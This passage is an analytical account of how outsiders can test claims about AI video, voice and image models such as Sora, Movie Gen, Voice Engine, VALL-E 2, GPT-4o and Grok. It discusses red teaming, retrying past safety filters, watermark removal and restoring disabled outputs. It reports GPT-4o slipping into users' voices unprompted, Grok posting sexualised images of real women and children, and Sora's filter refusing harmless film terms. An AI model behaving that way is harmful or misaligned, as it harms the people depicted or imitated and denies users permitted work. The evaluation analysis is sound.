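Within weeks, researchers began taking measurements from OpenAI's videos. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Sora Generates Videos with Stunning Geometrical Consistency*, collected ten clips and tested whether the scenes obeyed the geometry of a real camera moving through a real place. For comparison, they gave two rival systems, Runway's Gen-2 and Pika, the first frame of each Sora video and the same prompt.

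The test uses a rule about pairs of photographs. If a camera takes two pictures of a rigid scene from different positions, a point in the first picture can appear only along a particular line in the second. For a matching pair of points *x* and *x′*, the rule is

*x′*ᵀ*F x* = 0

where *F* is a 3 × 3 matrix that depends on the camera and its two positions. The researchers took pairs of frames from each video, used a standard program to find points that looked alike in both, and estimated the *F* that suited most of them. They then discarded every match that fell too far from its line. The share that survives, which they called the keep ratio, should be high if the scene holds its shape and low if walls bend or windows drift.

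In Sora's clip of the Amalfi coast, the program found an average of 5,441 matches per pair of frames and kept 3,857, or 71 per cent. It kept 18 per cent for Gen-2 and 6 per cent for Pika. Across the six scenes the paper reports, the program kept 62 to 78 per cent of matches for Sora, 10 to 40 per cent for Gen-2 and 5 to 30 per cent for Pika. Sora's percentage also fell more slowly as the researchers compared frames further apart.

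These measurements show that Sora could produce scenes with much more stable geometry than a viewer might have expected, and anyone could download the videos and repeat the calculation. They can't show how often Sora did so, because OpenAI had chosen the clips. The comparison also favoured Sora, because Li and colleagues describe no similar selection among the rivals' outputs, and the rivals had to continue from a picture Sora had made. Still, Gen-2's highest keep ratio was well below Sora's lowest, so Sora at its best was probably ahead.

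The sample was also narrow, with three of the six scenes showing coastal places (Amalfi, Big Sur and Santorini). The rule applies only to things that don't change shape, so a good keep ratio on a cliff is no evidence that Sora can show a glass breaking, one of the failures OpenAI had admitted.

*GeoT2V-Bench* (2026), which also rebuilds three-dimensional scenes from generated videos, found further problems with scoring videos by their geometry. Clips with little motion can be easy to reconstruct while providing little evidence of depth, and clips with more motion can score poorly because the reconstruction program cannot handle them. A developer could therefore get high scores by publishing slow, simple shots, without trying to deceive anyone.

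### "Air Head" and its discarded footage

OpenAI gave a few artists and film-makers early access to Sora and published some of their work. VentureBeat observed that they all praised Sora, which was unsurprising because OpenAI was unlikely to have published their films otherwise. The early-access program added three more rounds of selection. OpenAI chose the artists, the artists chose their best footage, and OpenAI chose which films to show.

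The best-known film was *Air Head*, by the Toronto company Shy Kids, about a man with a yellow balloon for a head. Patrick Cederberg, who handled its post-production, described the work in detail in fxguide's *Actually using SORA* (2024). Three people made the film in about one and a half to two weeks. Cederberg said they generated "hundreds" of clips of 10 to 20 seconds each to get about a minute and a half of finished film. He guessed the ratio of generated to used footage was 300 to 1, but said his maths was bad.

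His two estimates don't agree. Three hundred times 90 seconds is seven and a half hours of video, or between 1,350 and 2,700 clips of the lengths he gave. Three hundred clips averaging 15 seconds would give a ratio of only 50 to 1. The lower clip count fits the schedule more easily, since Cederberg said each clip took 10 to 20 minutes to generate. Generated one at a time, 300 clips would take 50 to 100 hours, and 1,350 would take at least 225. The team might have generated several at once, so the higher count is possible. Either way, viewers of *Air Head* saw only a small part of the footage generated for it.

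The 300 to 1 ratio is not a failure rate, because film-makers discard good footage for many reasons. Shy Kids worked as documentary makers do, collecting plenty of material and finding the story while editing. The team also deliberately asked for long clips to have more to cut from. Cederberg's estimate that Sora carried out a request for a camera pan about six times in ten is closer to a success rate, though only for that one instruction.

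The finished film also hid faults that were common in the raw footage. Sora sometimes drew a face on the balloon or gave it the wrong colour, and it could not keep the character the same from one shot to the next. Many clips came out in slow motion although nobody had asked for it. The team removed the faces, recoloured the balloon, changed the speed and used other software to raise the resolution. TechRadar's *Turns out the viral 'Air Head' Sora video wasn't purely the work* describes the same clean-up. Some of the consistency viewers saw in the film therefore came from editing rather than from Sora.

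Cederberg's account also provides early evidence about Sora's safeguards. Sora refused a prompt for an "Aronofsky type shot", in which the camera follows a character from behind in the manner of the director Darren Aronofsky, and another for a "Hitchcock zoom", an ordinary technical term. The filter was apparently blocking names to avoid copyright trouble, and it blocked harmless requests along with risky ones. Outsiders could not have learned this from the published clips, because refused prompts produce no clips.

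### Movie Gen's uncurated videos

Meta described its own video model, Movie Gen, in October 2024 and did not release it, but it published more useful evidence than OpenAI had. The paper *Movie Gen* (2024) introduced a set of 1,003 test prompts, and Meta released what it described as "non cherry picked" videos that the model had made from them.

This greatly reduces the selection effect. If each prompt has one unselected video, an outsider can watch them all, count the failures, and estimate the average success rate on those prompts to within about three percentage points. Other developers can run the same prompts on their own models and compare the results. With Google's DrawBench, outsiders had the prompts but not Imagen's pictures.

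The *Step-Video-T2V Technical Report* (2025) compared its model with Movie Gen using the videos Meta had published. It found the two comparable overall, although Movie Gen's videos had a higher resolution. The comparison required neither Meta's permission nor access to Movie Gen itself.

Meta's comparison of its Movie Gen model with Sora shows how awkward it is to assess a model from published clips alone. Meta could use Runway Gen3, LumaLabs and Kling 1.5, so its researchers generated videos from the test prompts with each and did not select among them. For Sora, they had only the clips OpenAI had published, which they thought were probably cherry-picked. They therefore gave Movie Gen the prompts behind those clips, generated five videos for each, and picked one by hand.

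Human raters then compared the pairs. Meta reported a net win rate, which is the percentage of comparisons its model won minus the percentage it lost. Movie Gen scored 8.2 against Sora for overall quality, which would mean about 54 wins and 46 losses per 100 comparisons if there were no ties. Meta called this only a moderate win because the standard deviation was about 5. Movie Gen's net win rate against Runway Gen3 was 35.

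Picking one video from five was a sensible attempt at fairness, but Meta didn't know how many clips OpenAI had chosen from. If a model produces an excellent clip one time in five, the best of five attempts will be excellent 67 per cent of the time, and the best of fifty almost always. The comparison was unfair to Movie Gen if OpenAI had chosen from fifty clips, but favoured Movie Gen if OpenAI had published its first attempts, so the result of 8.2 could be off in either direction by an unknown amount.

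Outsiders still couldn't run Meta's model, so they had to trust that Meta had not hand-picked the videos it released. They also couldn't try their own prompts. Meta had used 381 of the 1,003 test prompts to compare possible designs on a smaller version of the model. Choosing a design this way can favour the test prompts, so a model might do somewhat worse on requests its developer had never looked at.

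The released videos don't help outsiders assess safeguards either, because a fixed set of outputs can't show how the model responds to a forbidden request. They also cover only videos made from text. Movie Gen could also put a person from a photograph into a new video, and misuse of likeness is most worrying there. Meta tested this with 330 combinations of photograph and prompt, using 50 people whom the model had not seen in training. After the final training stage, raters found the face in the best frame at least somewhat similar to the person's 66 per cent of the time. Outsiders had no equivalent set of videos to check that figure against.

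### Three hours of open access, then a product

In November 2024, some of Sora's invited testers protested by opening it to everyone. They posted a working API key on Hugging Face with a manifesto accusing OpenAI of "art washing", meaning using artists to make the product look good. OpenAI shut off all access about three hours after the leak became public. The company replied that hundreds of artists had shaped Sora's development and that participation was voluntary.

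OpenAI's reply does not answer the complaint, since a company can use people mainly for publicity even if they volunteered. VentureBeat had already described the artists' published films as a promotional exercise. The artists' reasons for taking part matter less for assessing Sora than the fact that OpenAI chose both the artists and the films it showed.

For those three hours, members of the public could choose their own prompts and see results that OpenAI had not picked, but they could do little systematic testing. At the speed Cederberg had reported in April, one person generating clips one after another would have finished 9 to 18, too few to detect a rare fault. Many people together could have made more, but a researcher would have had to collect everyone's results, including the dull ones that people don't post.

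OpenAI launched Sora as a product about two weeks later. The *Sora System Card* listed misuse of likeness and misleading or explicit videos among the risks, and described red teaming by outsiders before the launch. Subscribers could now run their own prompts, and some were disappointed. A reviewer in techyes' *Openai sora ai video generator hands on* (2024) asked for a superhero flying through a city and landing on the Empire State Building, with the style changing to anime halfway through. The video matched only about half the instructions.

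A single reviewer's prompt is weak evidence, and a complicated request may fail where a simple one succeeds. But even a large set of disappointing results could have meant either that OpenAI had selected the February clips heavily or that the product ran a smaller or faster model than the one that made them. Users of the app couldn't tell which, because they couldn't run the February model. Public access in December therefore provided good evidence about the December product but only indirect evidence about the original claim.

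### Sora 2's safety figures and outside tests

OpenAI announced Sora 2 on 30 September 2025, with more accurate physics and synchronised sound. It opened the app by invitation, at first in the United States and Canada. This time OpenAI published safety figures with the launch. According to its *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), OpenAI obtained them by collecting thousands of adversarial prompts through red teaming and running them through a "helpful-only" version of the model, which was meant to comply with requests rather than refuse them. It then tested whether the product's filters would block the unsafe videos and let the harmless ones through.

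| Category | Unsafe videos blocked | Harmless videos let through |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 99.70% | 94.60% |
| Sexual content, with a real person's likeness | 98.40% | 97.60% |
| Extremism and hate | 96.82% | 99.11% |
| Sexual content, no real person's likeness | 96.04% | 96.20% |
| Political persuasion that breaks the rules | 95.52% | 98.67% |
| Violence and gore | 95.10% | 97.00% |

Reporting both columns is good practice, because a filter that blocks everything would score 100 per cent in the first and zero in the second. As with GPT-4's image input, though, OpenAI did not say how many prompts each percentage was based on, or whether it had kept the test prompts separate from the red teamers' findings that it used to adjust its filters.

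The figures describe one stage of the system. A user receives an unsafe video only if the prompt gets past the input filter, the model makes the video, and the output filter fails to stop it. The probability is the product of three numbers:

P(unsafe video reaches user) = P(prompt passes) × P(model makes it) × P(output filter misses it)

The table covers only the last stage, the output filter, which missed 4.9 per cent of unsafe videos in the violence and gore category. If half of the violent prompts passed the first filter and the model turned half of those into unsafe videos, about 1.2 per cent of attempts would succeed. The real figures for the first two stages are unknown, so the risk per attempt may be much lower than the figures in the table.

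But users can try again. At 1.2 per cent per attempt, someone who made sixty independent attempts would have a slightly better than even chance of getting at least one unsafe video. Like a developer choosing showcase clips, a malicious user needs only one success and can discard every failure, so a filter that stops nearly all attempts may still not stop a patient person.

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, tests AI products by asking the public version for a video supporting each of a set of claims already known to be false, then counting how many convincing videos it gets. The result covers the whole system as users encounter it, including the input filter. NewsGuard divides its count by the number of false claims it tried, while OpenAI divided by the number of videos that broke its rules, so the two rates measure different things.

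The two sets of results could therefore both be right, even if they look contradictory. Suppose a tester asks for a video of an election worker tearing up ballots. The video contains no nudity, gore or hateful symbols, and it might be a scene from a drama. It becomes a false news report when someone posts it with the name of a town and a date. A filter that blocks 95 per cent of rule-breaking political videos might let through nearly all videos like this one, because it would not classify them as breaking the rules. OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that some deceptive content depends heavily on context and that classifiers can't easily detect it. None of the six categories in its table measures how often Sora 2 would illustrate a false claim.

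The first weeks of use exposed other problems that the table did not cover. Users made videos with SpongeBob SquarePants and Pikachu, as TheWrap's *RIP Sora* recounts, and studios objected to a policy that required them to opt out. OpenAI had said it would not allow text prompts to generate public figures, but relatives of Robin Williams and other dead celebrities complained about videos of them. OpenAI later blocked videos of Martin Luther King Jr. and let estates opt out. The system card contained no information about how often the app would reproduce a copyrighted character or a dead person's likeness.

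OpenAI had also relied on a visible moving watermark to identify downloaded videos as artificial. On 7 October, a week after the launch, 404 Media reported that programs for removing the watermark had become common. No test of the model before release could have measured how common they would become, because that depended on what other people would build once the videos were circulating.

OpenAI was changing the safeguards during these weeks, so a researcher would need to know which filters were running on each date and repeat the same prompts to compare the system card properly with an outside test. Repeating the prompts was possible only while the product existed.

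### Closure and what nobody can rerun

OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it would shut down the Sora app and API. The Decoder's *Disney pulls out of OpenAI partnership* reports that OpenAI's chief financial officer attributed the decision to a lack of computing power. The web page for OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* now has a footnote stating that the product has been unavailable since 26 April. The API closed on 24 September. The card's safety figures remain public, but outsiders can no longer test the system.

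The closure also affects research unrelated to safety. *Thinking with Video* (2025) tested whether Sora 2 could answer reasoning questions by generating a video. For each text-based question, the researchers took one answer from the video's last frame and another from a transcript of its audio, and GPT-4o marked both. They found surprisingly good results, and the spoken answers were generally more accurate than the written ones.

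For one kind of visual puzzle, the researchers generated five videos and took the most common answer. Unlike choosing the best of five, a vote does not require anyone to know the right answer. If a model is right 20 per cent of the time on a question with two possible answers, at least one of five attempts will be right 67 per cent of the time, but the majority will be right only 6 per cent. The majority-vote result was therefore a fair measure of what a user could get from Sora 2 without knowing the solution.

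Other researchers could once have repeated these tests with new questions or more attempts, and investigated where the correct answers came from. OpenAI's 2024 report described a language model that expanded users' prompts before they reached the first Sora. If Sora 2 worked similarly, the language model might have solved some of the problems and passed the solutions to the video model. Researchers could have looked for signs of this by comparing Sora 2's results on questions the language model could easily solve with its results on questions the language model could not.

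If the researchers kept their videos, others can still check the scoring by marking the answers again, but this would not show whether Sora 2 would produce similar answers a second time. Meta's published Movie Gen videos can be rechecked in the same way, with the same limit. Without a copy of the model, an outside tester can preserve at most the outputs, prompts, dates and number of attempts.

Sora may return in some form. On 12 October 2026, The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* reported talks about giving Sora to a start-up that makes AI video tools for film-makers. The start-up's founders include Bill Peebles, who used to lead Sora's research, and the Hollywood producer Jeffrey Katzenberg. PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s Video Model Sora Could Get a Second Act* (2026) relays that it was unclear whether the start-up would get the model's weights, but that it could customise the model substantially.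 The deal had not closed, according to Xataka's *Hace siete meses, OpenAI mató su IA de generación de vídeo*.

Such a deal would not by itself let anyone repeat the earlier tests. The start-up would decide who could use the model, and a customised version with new filters might produce different results from the old prompts. A researcher checking a result from 2025 would need the 2025 model, and also the 2025 filters if the result concerned safety.

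## 2024 and 2025: voice and image output held back inside released models

OpenAI built a speech model called Voice Engine in late 2022 and began using it for ChatGPT's spoken replies in September 2023. On 29 March 2024 it announced that the model could also imitate a speaker after 15 seconds of audio, but only selected partners could use it that way. Sora was still closed to the public at that point, whereas Voice Engine was already in daily use without public access to voice imitation. In May 2024 OpenAI did something similar with GPT-4o, releasing it for text while demonstrating voice and image output that users could not yet try.

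### Preset voices and copied voices

Voice Engine takes a text and a short recording of someone speaking. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024), it starts with random noise and removes it in steps until the result resembles how that speaker would read the text. OpenAI does not retrain or adjust the model for each speaker, so everything specific to a voice comes from the recording.

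OpenAI therefore could not leave voice copying out of the model. In November 2023 the company opened a text-to-speech API with six preset voices, each based on a 15-second sample from a professional actor. Developers supplied the text and picked one of the six samples, and the model in effect copied the voice of an actor who had agreed to it. OpenAI withheld the option to copy a voice from any recording the user chose.

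Users had little chance of working this out. Even Simon Willison, a programmer who had built a command-line tool on the API, was surprised by how short the samples were. Willison (2024) wrote in *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* that he had assumed OpenAI trained its main voices on much larger samples. Some policymakers knew more, because OpenAI had been showing them what the technology could do since the summer of 2023.

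Outsiders could use the API to give the model any text and listen for mispronounced names or garbled sentences. But they could learn very little about how well it copied voices, because they heard it copy only six people, all professionals whom OpenAI had selected. A model that copies a trained actor well might do badly with a strong regional accent or a recording from a cheap phone.

The March announcement, OpenAI's *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024), added examples from the partners but no measurements of how close the copies were. HeyGen, a video company, used Voice Engine to translate people's speech while keeping their voices, and found that a French speaker's voice kept its French accent in English. Doctors at the Norman Prince Neurosciences Institute used audio from a school project video to recreate the voice of the young patient who had made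 it, after a brain tumour took away her fluent speech. This is some evidence that the model could work from an ordinary recording, which matters for fraud as well as medicine, but it is a single success that OpenAI chose to publish.

OpenAI's partners had to get explicit consent from each speaker and tell audiences that the voices were artificial. They could not build tools that let individual users create their own voices. OpenAI also watermarked the audio and monitored how the partners used the model. The company said that any wider release of such technology, by OpenAI or anyone else, should require a check that the original speaker was knowingly adding their voice, and a "no-go voice list" that would detect and block voices too similar to those of prominent people.

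### Custom voices for approved customers

OpenAI had planned a larger launch. BGR's *ChatGPT delayed a feature that people shouldn’t be allowed to use anyway* (2025) repeats a TechCrunch report that the company meant to add Voice Engine to its API on 7 March 2024, under the name Custom Voices, for 100 developers whose apps had a social benefit or used the technology responsibly. OpenAI postponed the launch and announced the tool three weeks later without opening sign-ups. In May 2025 it was still testing Voice Engine with a limited set of partners.

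OpenAI eventually offered a product called Custom Voices, which ran on newer speech models. In December 2025, Salama's *Updates for developers building with voice* (2025) announced "broader access" to it, but only for eligible customers. When OpenAI added its voice model GPT-Live-1 to the API in September 2026, it still told developers who wanted a custom voice to contact the sales team (OpenAI, *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API*, 2026).

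By late October 2026, OpenAI required approved customers to upload a recording of the speaker reading a fixed consent sentence and a voice sample of at most 60 seconds for the model to copy. The system rejects the sample if the two voices don't match. This requirement is a version of the first condition from 2024. OpenAI's developer guide doesn't mention a no-go list, although the company could run one without telling customers. Only approved customers can test whether the check accepts a synthetic recording of the consent sentence.

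Every API customer can also create a new voice without a recording, by describing traits such as its accent, pitch and perceived age. OpenAI tells users not to ask for an imitation of a named person. Outsiders can test how well the system imitates a voice from a description by describing a well-known voice without naming its owner and measuring how closely the result matches. They would not learn from this how well the system copies voices from recordings.

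Outsiders can also test the watermark now. OpenAI announced on 31 July, in *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026), that supported GPT-Live audio carried a SynthID watermark and that a public tool could detect it. A researcher can generate a hundred clips, compress them or re-record them from a loudspeaker, and count how many the tool still detects.

Several start-ups already sold voice-copying technology when OpenAI announced Voice Engine (Fortune, 2024), so OpenAI's caution did not keep it from the public. xAI lets customers copy a voice through its web console from a clip of up to 120 seconds. Outsiders can use these services to study how easily someone could fool a relative or a bank with a copied voice, much as they used Stable Diffusion in place of Imagen.

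### VALL-E 2 and the claim of human parity

Microsoft's researchers published many more measurements of VALL-E 2, the successor to VALL-E, but gave outsiders no access. They called it the first system to reach "human parity" at speaking in the voice of someone it had not heard in training. They wrote that it was purely a research project, with no plans to put it in a product or expand public access.

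*VALL-E 2* defines parity narrowly, as synthetic speech that does at least as well as real recordings on three measures: how accurately it speaks the words, how natural it sounds and how much it resembles the speaker. The paper limits its claim to two collections of people reading aloud, LibriSpeech and VCTK. LibriSpeech comes from the same audiobook project as the model's training data, though with different readers. VCTK has a wider range of accents.

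Twenty native speakers of American English judged naturalness and resemblance, using one test sentence for each of 40 LibriSpeech speakers and 60 VCTK speakers. To judge resemblance, they compared each clip with the sample the model had copied and scored it from 1 to 5. They scored real recordings of the same speaker the same way. The researchers tested two versions of VALL-E 2, and the table gives the higher score in each case.

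| Test | Real recording | VALL-E 2 |
|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech | 4.13 | 4.61 |
| VCTK, 3-second sample | 4.47 | 4.47 |
| VCTK, 5-second sample | 4.53 | 4.28 |
| VCTK, 10-second sample | 4.74 | 4.26 |

In the LibriSpeech test, where the model beat the speakers' real recordings, listeners rated similarity to a single sample of each voice. A real reader's tone and pace change from one sentence to the next, whereas a model that copies the sample closely may keep its tone and pace. The original VALL-E, which the team retrained for the comparison, also beat the real recordings, scoring 4.45. A high score therefore shows that a model matches a sample well, which is slightly different from being indistinguishable from the person.

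On VCTK, the generated speech matched the real recordings in resemblance to the speaker only with three-second samples. With longer samples, the real recordings scored higher, probably because listeners had more of the genuine voice to compare. One version scored 4.26 with ten-second samples, but its margin of error is wide, so its shortfall is uncertain. The other version scored 3.95 with a much smaller margin of error, which puts it clearly below the real recordings.

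A speaker-recognition program also rated the real recordings higher, giving them an average similarity of 0.779 on LibriSpeech, compared with 0.643 for the version of VALL-E 2 that listeners had scored at 4.61. Part of the difference comes from the audio compression the model uses, since real recordings put through the same compression scored 0.715. For a bank that identifies customers by voice, the program's score is more relevant than the listeners' opinions. But a copy that scores lower than the genuine voice can still pass the check if its score is above the bank's threshold.

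The number of attempts mattered too. In the VCTK test with three-second samples, a speech-recognition program found errors in 0.3 per cent of the words in real recordings and 0.9 per cent in VALL-E 2's first attempts. When the researchers generated five versions of each sentence and kept the best, the error rate fell to zero. The best-of-five result is more relevant to fraud, because an impostor can also keep the best of several attempts.

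The published evidence supports the claim that VALL-E 2 could use a clean sample a few seconds long to imitate a person reading aloud about as convincingly as a real recording. It does not cover conversation, shouting or a noisy phone line, and the researchers wrote that the result depends on the sample's length, quality and background noise. Outsiders could not test these conditions. By contrast, anyone could have Voice Engine read any sentence, but only in voices that OpenAI had chosen.

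### What GPT-4o contained

GPT-4o accepts text, sound, images and video, and it can produce text, sound and images. A single neural network handles all of them, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024). In ChatGPT's older voice mode, Voice Engine read a language model's text replies aloud. People who talked to ChatGPT in June 2024 were still hearing Voice Engine, so they could not have learned anything from it about GPT-4o's own voice, even if GPT-4o had written the words.

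OpenAI released GPT-4o with text output only. The new voice mode was in a limited trial when OpenAI published the system card in August 2024. Image output followed in March 2025, ten months after OpenAI demonstrated it.

OpenAI restricted the model's voice in several ways. It did not let users upload a voice to copy. It trained the model to follow a sample of the permitted voice, included in the hidden instructions at the start of each conversation. A separate program, a classifier, checked the output and stopped it if the voice changed. For the limited trial, OpenAI also instructed the model not to sing and built filters to block music, so a tester who asked for a song and got none would not have learned whether the model could sing.

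GPT-4o's preset voice thus depended on the same general ability that Voice Engine used, which is to generate speech in the voice of an audio sample. OpenAI controlled the sample, but the conversation also contained the user's own voice, and the model sometimes imitated that instead.

### Red teaming and the imitated voices

More than 100 people from outside OpenAI red-teamed GPT-4o in four phases between early March and late June 2024. They came from 29 countries and spoke 45 languages between them.

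| Phase | Red teamers | What they tested |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | Early versions with text and speech, one exchange at a time |
| 2 | 30 | Versions with early safeguards, which also accepted images |
| 3 | 65 | Later versions with improved safeguards, which also produced images |
| 4 | 65 | Near-final versions in the iPhone app, with live conversation and video input |

Testers used an internal tool in the first three phases. In the fourth they used an app, which was closer to what users would get and so better for testing interruptions and delays. With just over 100 testers covering 45 languages, most languages probably had only a few testers, too few to catch rare faults.

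During testing, the model occasionally began speaking in the voice of the person talking to it, without being asked. OpenAI called these instances rare but gave no rate. The web edition of the card includes a recording of the model slipping into a red teamer's voice. People who built voice products on Voice Engine could not have run into this fault, because Voice Engine read text aloud and did not take in the user's speech.

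*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) describes how the discovery led to new safeguards and to tests for detecting a change of voice. Without the red teamers, OpenAI might have tested only for deliberate impersonation. Accidental imitation is less useful to a criminal, but it shows that the model can copy a voice. It could also frighten a user who hears the model reply in their own voice.

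OpenAI reported recall and precision for the classifier that detects such changes. Recall, the share of real deviations that it catches, was 1.0 in every language. Precision, the share of its alarms that are correct, was 0.96 in English and 0.95 in other languages.

A recall of 1.0 means that the classifier caught every "meaningful" deviation from the preset voice in OpenAI's internal test, but OpenAI did not say how different a voice had to be to count. The test included other preset voices, clips in which the model had picked up a voice from the user's input, and a variety of human voices. As with GPT-4's image refusals, OpenAI did not state the size of the test, so the true miss rate may be above zero. The hardest case would be a user who already sounds like the preset voice, and the card doesn't include the number of such people in the test.

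Precision depends heavily on how common deviations are. If the test had 100 conversations with a deviation and 100 without, a precision of 0.96 would mean about four false alarms among the 100 ordinary conversations. If only one conversation in 1,000 deviates in real use, the same classifier would raise about 40 false alarms for each correct one. OpenAI did not publish the mix of conversations in its test, so readers can't work out how often the product would cut people off by mistake. It acknowledged that the classifier might disconnect more conversations than necessary in languages other than English.

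### The persuasion experiment

A convincing voice might also change people's minds. OpenAI tested this with over 3,800 participants in US states where the Senate seat was unlikely to change parties. Some listened to a recorded clip, and others had a conversation with either GPT-4o or a human. The researchers measured how much each shifted participants' party preference in a hypothetical election.

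GPT-4o's clips were 78 per cent as persuasive as human clips, and its conversations were 65 per cent as persuasive as human conversations. A week later, OpenAI measured effects of 0.8 per cent for the AI conversations and −0.72 per cent for the AI clips. Participants heard the opposing arguments in a debriefing only after this second survey, so the debriefing can't explain why the effects faded. OpenAI rated the voice model's persuasion risk as low.

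These percentages compare the AI with humans and don't show how much anyone's opinion moved. An AI clip would have shifted opinion by 3.9 points if a human clip shifted it by five, but by only 0.39 points if the human clip shifted it by half a point. The comparison also ignores scale. A campaign would need thousands of volunteers to hold ten thousand conversations in an evening, whereas a company with enough computers could run them all at once. An AI could therefore change more minds in total even if it were less persuasive in each conversation.

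The experiment also provides little evidence about copied voices. OpenAI described no test in which participants heard GPT-4o speak in the voice of someone they knew or admired, though a copied voice seems most likely to make a message more persuasive in that case.

### What users could repeat

After OpenAI released the voice mode, outsiders could repeat some of the company's tests. Restricting the model to preset voices did not affect tests of how it responds to other people's voices, because users could play it any recording.

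| OpenAI's test | OpenAI's result | Could users repeat it? |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse to identify someone from their voice | 98% correct, up from 83% in an early version | Yes, for the released version |
| Name the speaker of a famous quotation | 83% correct, up from 70% | Yes, for the released version |
| Refuse or hedge guesses about a speaker's traits | 84% correct, up from 60% | Yes, for the released version |
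| Stop the output if the voice changes | All meaningful changes caught | No, because users can't count the changes it blocked |
| Spoken persuasion | 65% to 78% of the human effect | Yes, with preset voices and several thousand participants |

On some issues, users could produce better evidence than OpenAI had. The company used Voice Engine to convert existing written tests into speech so that it could reuse them. To see whether accents mattered, it generated spoken questions in three preset voices and 27 other English-speaking voices. The model performed slightly, but not significantly, worse with the 27. OpenAI acknowledged that synthetic questions lack the background noise and overlapping talk found in a kitchen or car. It also had anecdotal evidence that noise, echoes and interruptions weakened the model's safeguards. Outsiders could investigate these effects with ordinary microphones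 and volunteers.

They could not separate the model from its safeguards, however. As with Sora 2's unsafe videos, how often an imitated voice reaches a user depends on both. If the model imitates users in 5 per cent of conversations and the classifier misses 1 per cent of these, users would hear an imitation in one conversation out of 2,000. A model that imitates users that rarely, with no classifier, would give the same result. But if the classifier stopped working, the first product's rate would rise a hundredfold, to 5 per cent of conversations.

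Refusals cause a similar problem when testers measure what a model can do. If refusals count as wrong answers, a model could score 60 per cent by answering everything and being right 60 per cent of the time, or by refusing 40 per cent of the questions and getting all the others right. Reporting refusals separately helps, but a model's accuracy on the questions it answered is still an imperfect measure of its ability if the refused questions were harder or easier.

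*A Preliminary Exploration with GPT-4o Voice Mode* (2025) reports refusal rates beside its scores. In one task, GPT-4o had to decide whether a phone call was spam, and it refused none of the questions. It scored 100 per cent on two of the three sets of recordings and 15.79 per cent on the third. Most of the other audio models did about as well on the third set as on the rest, so those recordings were probably not much harder. Refusals can't explain the low score either, so the most likely explanation is a weakness in the model. GPT-4o also did worse than most of the other models at recognising machine-generated speech.

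OpenAI can separate a model's own behavior from the effect of its safeguards because it can switch the safeguards off. For GPT-Live in 2026, its internal and external red teamers started with a version that had no safety training and tested without the surrounding filters. The *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) reports that the models followed OpenAI's policy on voice cloning and impersonation by default. If so, that would be stronger evidence about the models themselves than a test of the finished product could provide. But the card gives no number of attempts or failure rate for these tests, and ChatGPT users can't remove the filters to check.

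### Nine months without pictures

The third phase of red teaming shows that GPT-4o could produce images by June 2024 at the latest. At least 65 people could therefore use that ability roughly nine months before the public. The system card reported little of what they learned about it because it focused on speech and on the model's responses to text and images. Other researchers could test how GPT-4o interpreted photographs, but they had only OpenAI's samples of the images it produced.

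Results from the third phase would not have settled how safe the later product was in any case, because a red teamer who tried to make a deepfake in June 2024 would have been testing different safeguards. BGR noted that OpenAI released ChatGPT's image output in March 2025 with laxer safety policies, and that users then made deepfakes. BGR did not count them, so its report does not show how common they were.

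A developer can also publish a model's weights with one of its outputs disabled, but the ability to produce that output can remain in the weights. Meta released Chameleon, a multimodal model, without image output, and researchers reported restoring it. Outsiders could not attempt this with GPT-4o because OpenAI kept the weights on its own servers.

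## Why developers hold modalities back, and which reasons can be checked

OpenAI kept GPT-4o's image output from the public for ten months and still limits voice copying to approved customers. It cited misuse as a reason for withholding voice copying, as Google had for Imagen, Microsoft for VALL-E and Meta for Voicebox. The developers may be sincere, but citing misuse also suggests that their tools work well enough to be dangerous. Other possible reasons for holding back include legal exposure, running costs, poor quality and the publicity an announcement brings. Outsiders who know which reason applies can predict what would have to change before the public gets access.

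### Misuse

Elon Musk's company xAI released its chatbot Grok first and restricted it later. In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok's public account there to edit photographs of real women and children, removing their clothes or putting them in bikinis, and Grok posted the results publicly. Interest surged on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images of all kinds from then until 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before.

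Several groups estimated how many of the images were sexualised. Conger and colleagues, writing for The New York Times, ran 525,000 of them through two AI models, one to detect women and one to identify sexual images, then checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate analysed a random sample of 20,000 images with the help of AI. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) covers over 20,000 images from the start of the wave.

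| | Period | What it counted | Share of images | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The New York Times | 31 December to 8 January (sample from 1 to 7 January) | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% | 1.8 million |
| CCDH | 29 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of men, women or children | 65% | 3.0 million |
| AI Forensics | Up to 2 January | People in minimal attire | 53% | None given |

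The two totals differ by over a million, largely because the groups counted different things. The Times counted only women and aimed for a conservative figure. CCDH included men and children, and its definition covered anyone in underwear or swimwear. It did not assess whether the people shown had consented, according to Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days*. Its total may therefore include some pictures that the people in them had asked for. AI Forensics found that 81 per cent of the people in minimal attire appeared to be women. That is roughly 43 per cent of all its images, close to the Times' figure, although AI Forensics said it does not claim that its findings hold beyond its own data.

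CCDH's main figure of 65 per cent has a sampling error of only about 0.7 percentage points, because it comes from a random sample of 20,000. The figure for children is less certain. CCDH found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and scaled up to 4.6 million posts to estimate a total of about 23,000, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Sampling error alone could put the true number anywhere between about 19,000 and 28,000, and mistakes in judging age could move it further.

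Outsiders never had figures this good for Imagen or the first Sora. They could count the pictures Grok posted publicly, including the bad ones, but not those people made privately in its app or on its website.

The number of images rose fourteenfold, and the Times links the surge to Musk's post. If that is right, no pre-release test of the model could have predicted the scale of the abuse. Red teamers can measure how often a model complies with requests to undress someone, but they can't predict how many people will make those requests after a celebrity jokes about it.

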